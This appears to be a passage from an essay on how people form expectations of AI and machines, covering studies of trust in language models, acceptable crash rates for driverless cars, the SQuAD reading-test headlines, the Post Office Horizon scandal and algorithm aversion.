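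In a comment under the article, for example, a reader described asking ChatGPT for code to set up a small computer. The code worked fairly well after a few bug fixes, but one value looked wrong. When he asked for the working, ChatGPT gave him neatly formatted steps that included wrongly dividing 4,000 by 50 to get 200. A person who made this mistake would probably do the rest of the job badly, but ChatGPT did not.

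Dreyfuss and Raux tested this kind of inference in *Human Learning about AI*, first circulated in 2024. Their participants took an AI's failure on a task that people find easy as strong evidence that it was bad in general, and its success on a task that people find hard as strong evidence that it was good. Both inferences led to poor decisions about when to use the AI. Someone reasoning this way would conclude that a model that miscounts coffee mugs can't do research mathematics, or that one that does research mathematics must be able to count mugs. GPT-6 Astra and its successors have shown that both conclusions are unreliable.

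Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of people predicting where a model would succeed after seeing one of its answers. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. This is because a weak model fails often enough to put people off, while people come to trust a stronger model and then rely on it for questions it gets wrong.

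The way an answer is written also affects trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's uncertainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

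These experiments used models that are now old, so their error rates are out of date. The human habits they measured may change more slowly. Language models have produced stronger results in mathematics since another commenter on Hackaday declared that they had already passed their peak.

### How safe a driverless car has to be

Researchers can measure what people demand of machines directly by asking what crash rate they would accept from driverless cars. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people to judge various levels of traffic risk, which some were told came from human drivers and others from driverless cars. By comparing the levels that the same share of each group accepted, they estimated that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. For half the respondents to find the risk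 from driverless cars broadly acceptable, it would have to be about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

Waymo reports that its cars have about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them five to six times as safe by that measure. If the survey's standards also apply to injuries, this would meet the lower standard but fall far short of the higher one.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) used three studies of 4,566 people to examine why people demand such high safety from self-driving cars. The causes they identified included algorithm aversion and people's high opinion of their own driving. A driver who believes she crashes half as often as average would see no improvement in a car that also crashes half as often as average. If she wants a car twice as safe as she thinks she is, it must be four times as safe as the average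 driver. Most people can't be much better than average, but a sober and careful driver may be right to think she is.

Control probably also affects what people expect of machines. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about a thousand times higher in activities they choose, such as skiing, than in those imposed on them, though later researchers disputed the size of this ratio. A passenger in a driverless car chooses to get in but can't slow down when the road looks icy, and a pedestrian hasn't chosen the risk at all.

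People can also have unbiased reasons for demanding that self-driving cars be safer than human drivers, not just as safe. The safety of a new system is uncertain, so a car that seems slightly safer than a human driver may turn out to be slightly less safe. A single software fault can also affect thousands of cars at once, unlike one driver's bad habit. These are reasons to require a margin of safety, but they don't by themselves justify requiring the cars to be a hundred times safer.

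People's survey answers may also differ from their behavior. A respondent who demands a hundredfold improvement might still take a driverless taxi if it arrived before one with a driver.

### How a test score becomes a claim of mastery

Most people hear about AI through announcements and headlines, which often present a score on a narrow test as a broad ability. In January 2018, the Chinese company Alibaba and Microsoft each announced that its software had beaten people on SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University. Newsweek's headline was *Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans, Putting Millions of Jobs at Risk*.

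Each question in the test comes with a passage from Wikipedia, and the answer is always a phrase in that passage. Alibaba's program matched the expected phrase exactly on 82.44% of the questions, compared with 82.30% for humans. On a hidden test of about 9,500 questions, that is a lead of about 13 questions, which is small enough to be due to chance. The program still got more than one question in six wrong by this measure, so it was far from perfect even on this test.

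The human score came from paid online workers, who lost credit under exact matching when they chose slightly different words, such as "in 1066" instead of "1066". On a second measure that gave credit for partial matches, people still scored higher, 91.2 to 88.6.

Jia and Liang (2017) had already found evidence that such programs didn't read as people do. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they added a misleading sentence to each passage without changing the right answer, and the average score of 16 programs fell from 75% to 36%. Alibaba's newer program may have done better, but its score on the ordinary test couldn't show whether it did.

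The headline presented a tie as a win, a result on one test as reading ability in general, and reading ability as the ability to do whole jobs. Coverage of GPT-6 Astra made a different mistake with ARC-AGI-3, by comparing scores from two different harnesses. The original number was correct in both cases.

Experts can also assume too quickly that an AI system that is good at one task will replace the people whose job includes it. Prospect reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said nine years earlier that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that AI would outperform them. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. The hiring doesn't show that the models read scans badly, since radiologists do other work and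 demand for scans may have grown.

### Trusting too much and giving up too soon

High expectations of machines can lead to two opposite mistakes. One is to trust a system because machines supposedly don't make errors. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 local post office operators of theft, fraud or false accounting, based on figures from an accounting system called Horizon. Horizon had faults that could create false shortfalls, but the Post Office insisted for years that the system was robust. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the accused had little access to such evidence. In 2024, Parliament overturned the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

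Seeing a robot make an error doesn't always end this kind of trust. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had 26 people follow a robot to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off a smoke alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, although they had come in through a marked exit. People under pressure may follow any guide that seems reliable, and some may have guessed that the emergency wasn't real.

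The opposite mistake is to dismiss a system because it made an error, without asking how often it errs or what would replace it. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose a worse forecaster over a model they had seen make errors.

Suppose a doctor misses 5% of tumours on a certain kind of scan and a program misses 2%. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, the doctor would miss 50 and the program 20. A hospital that dropped the program after its first miss would miss 30 more tumours, while one that assumed the program never missed any would send 20 patients home without treatment. If the doctor and the program both read every scan and their misses were independent, only about one tumour would be missed by both.
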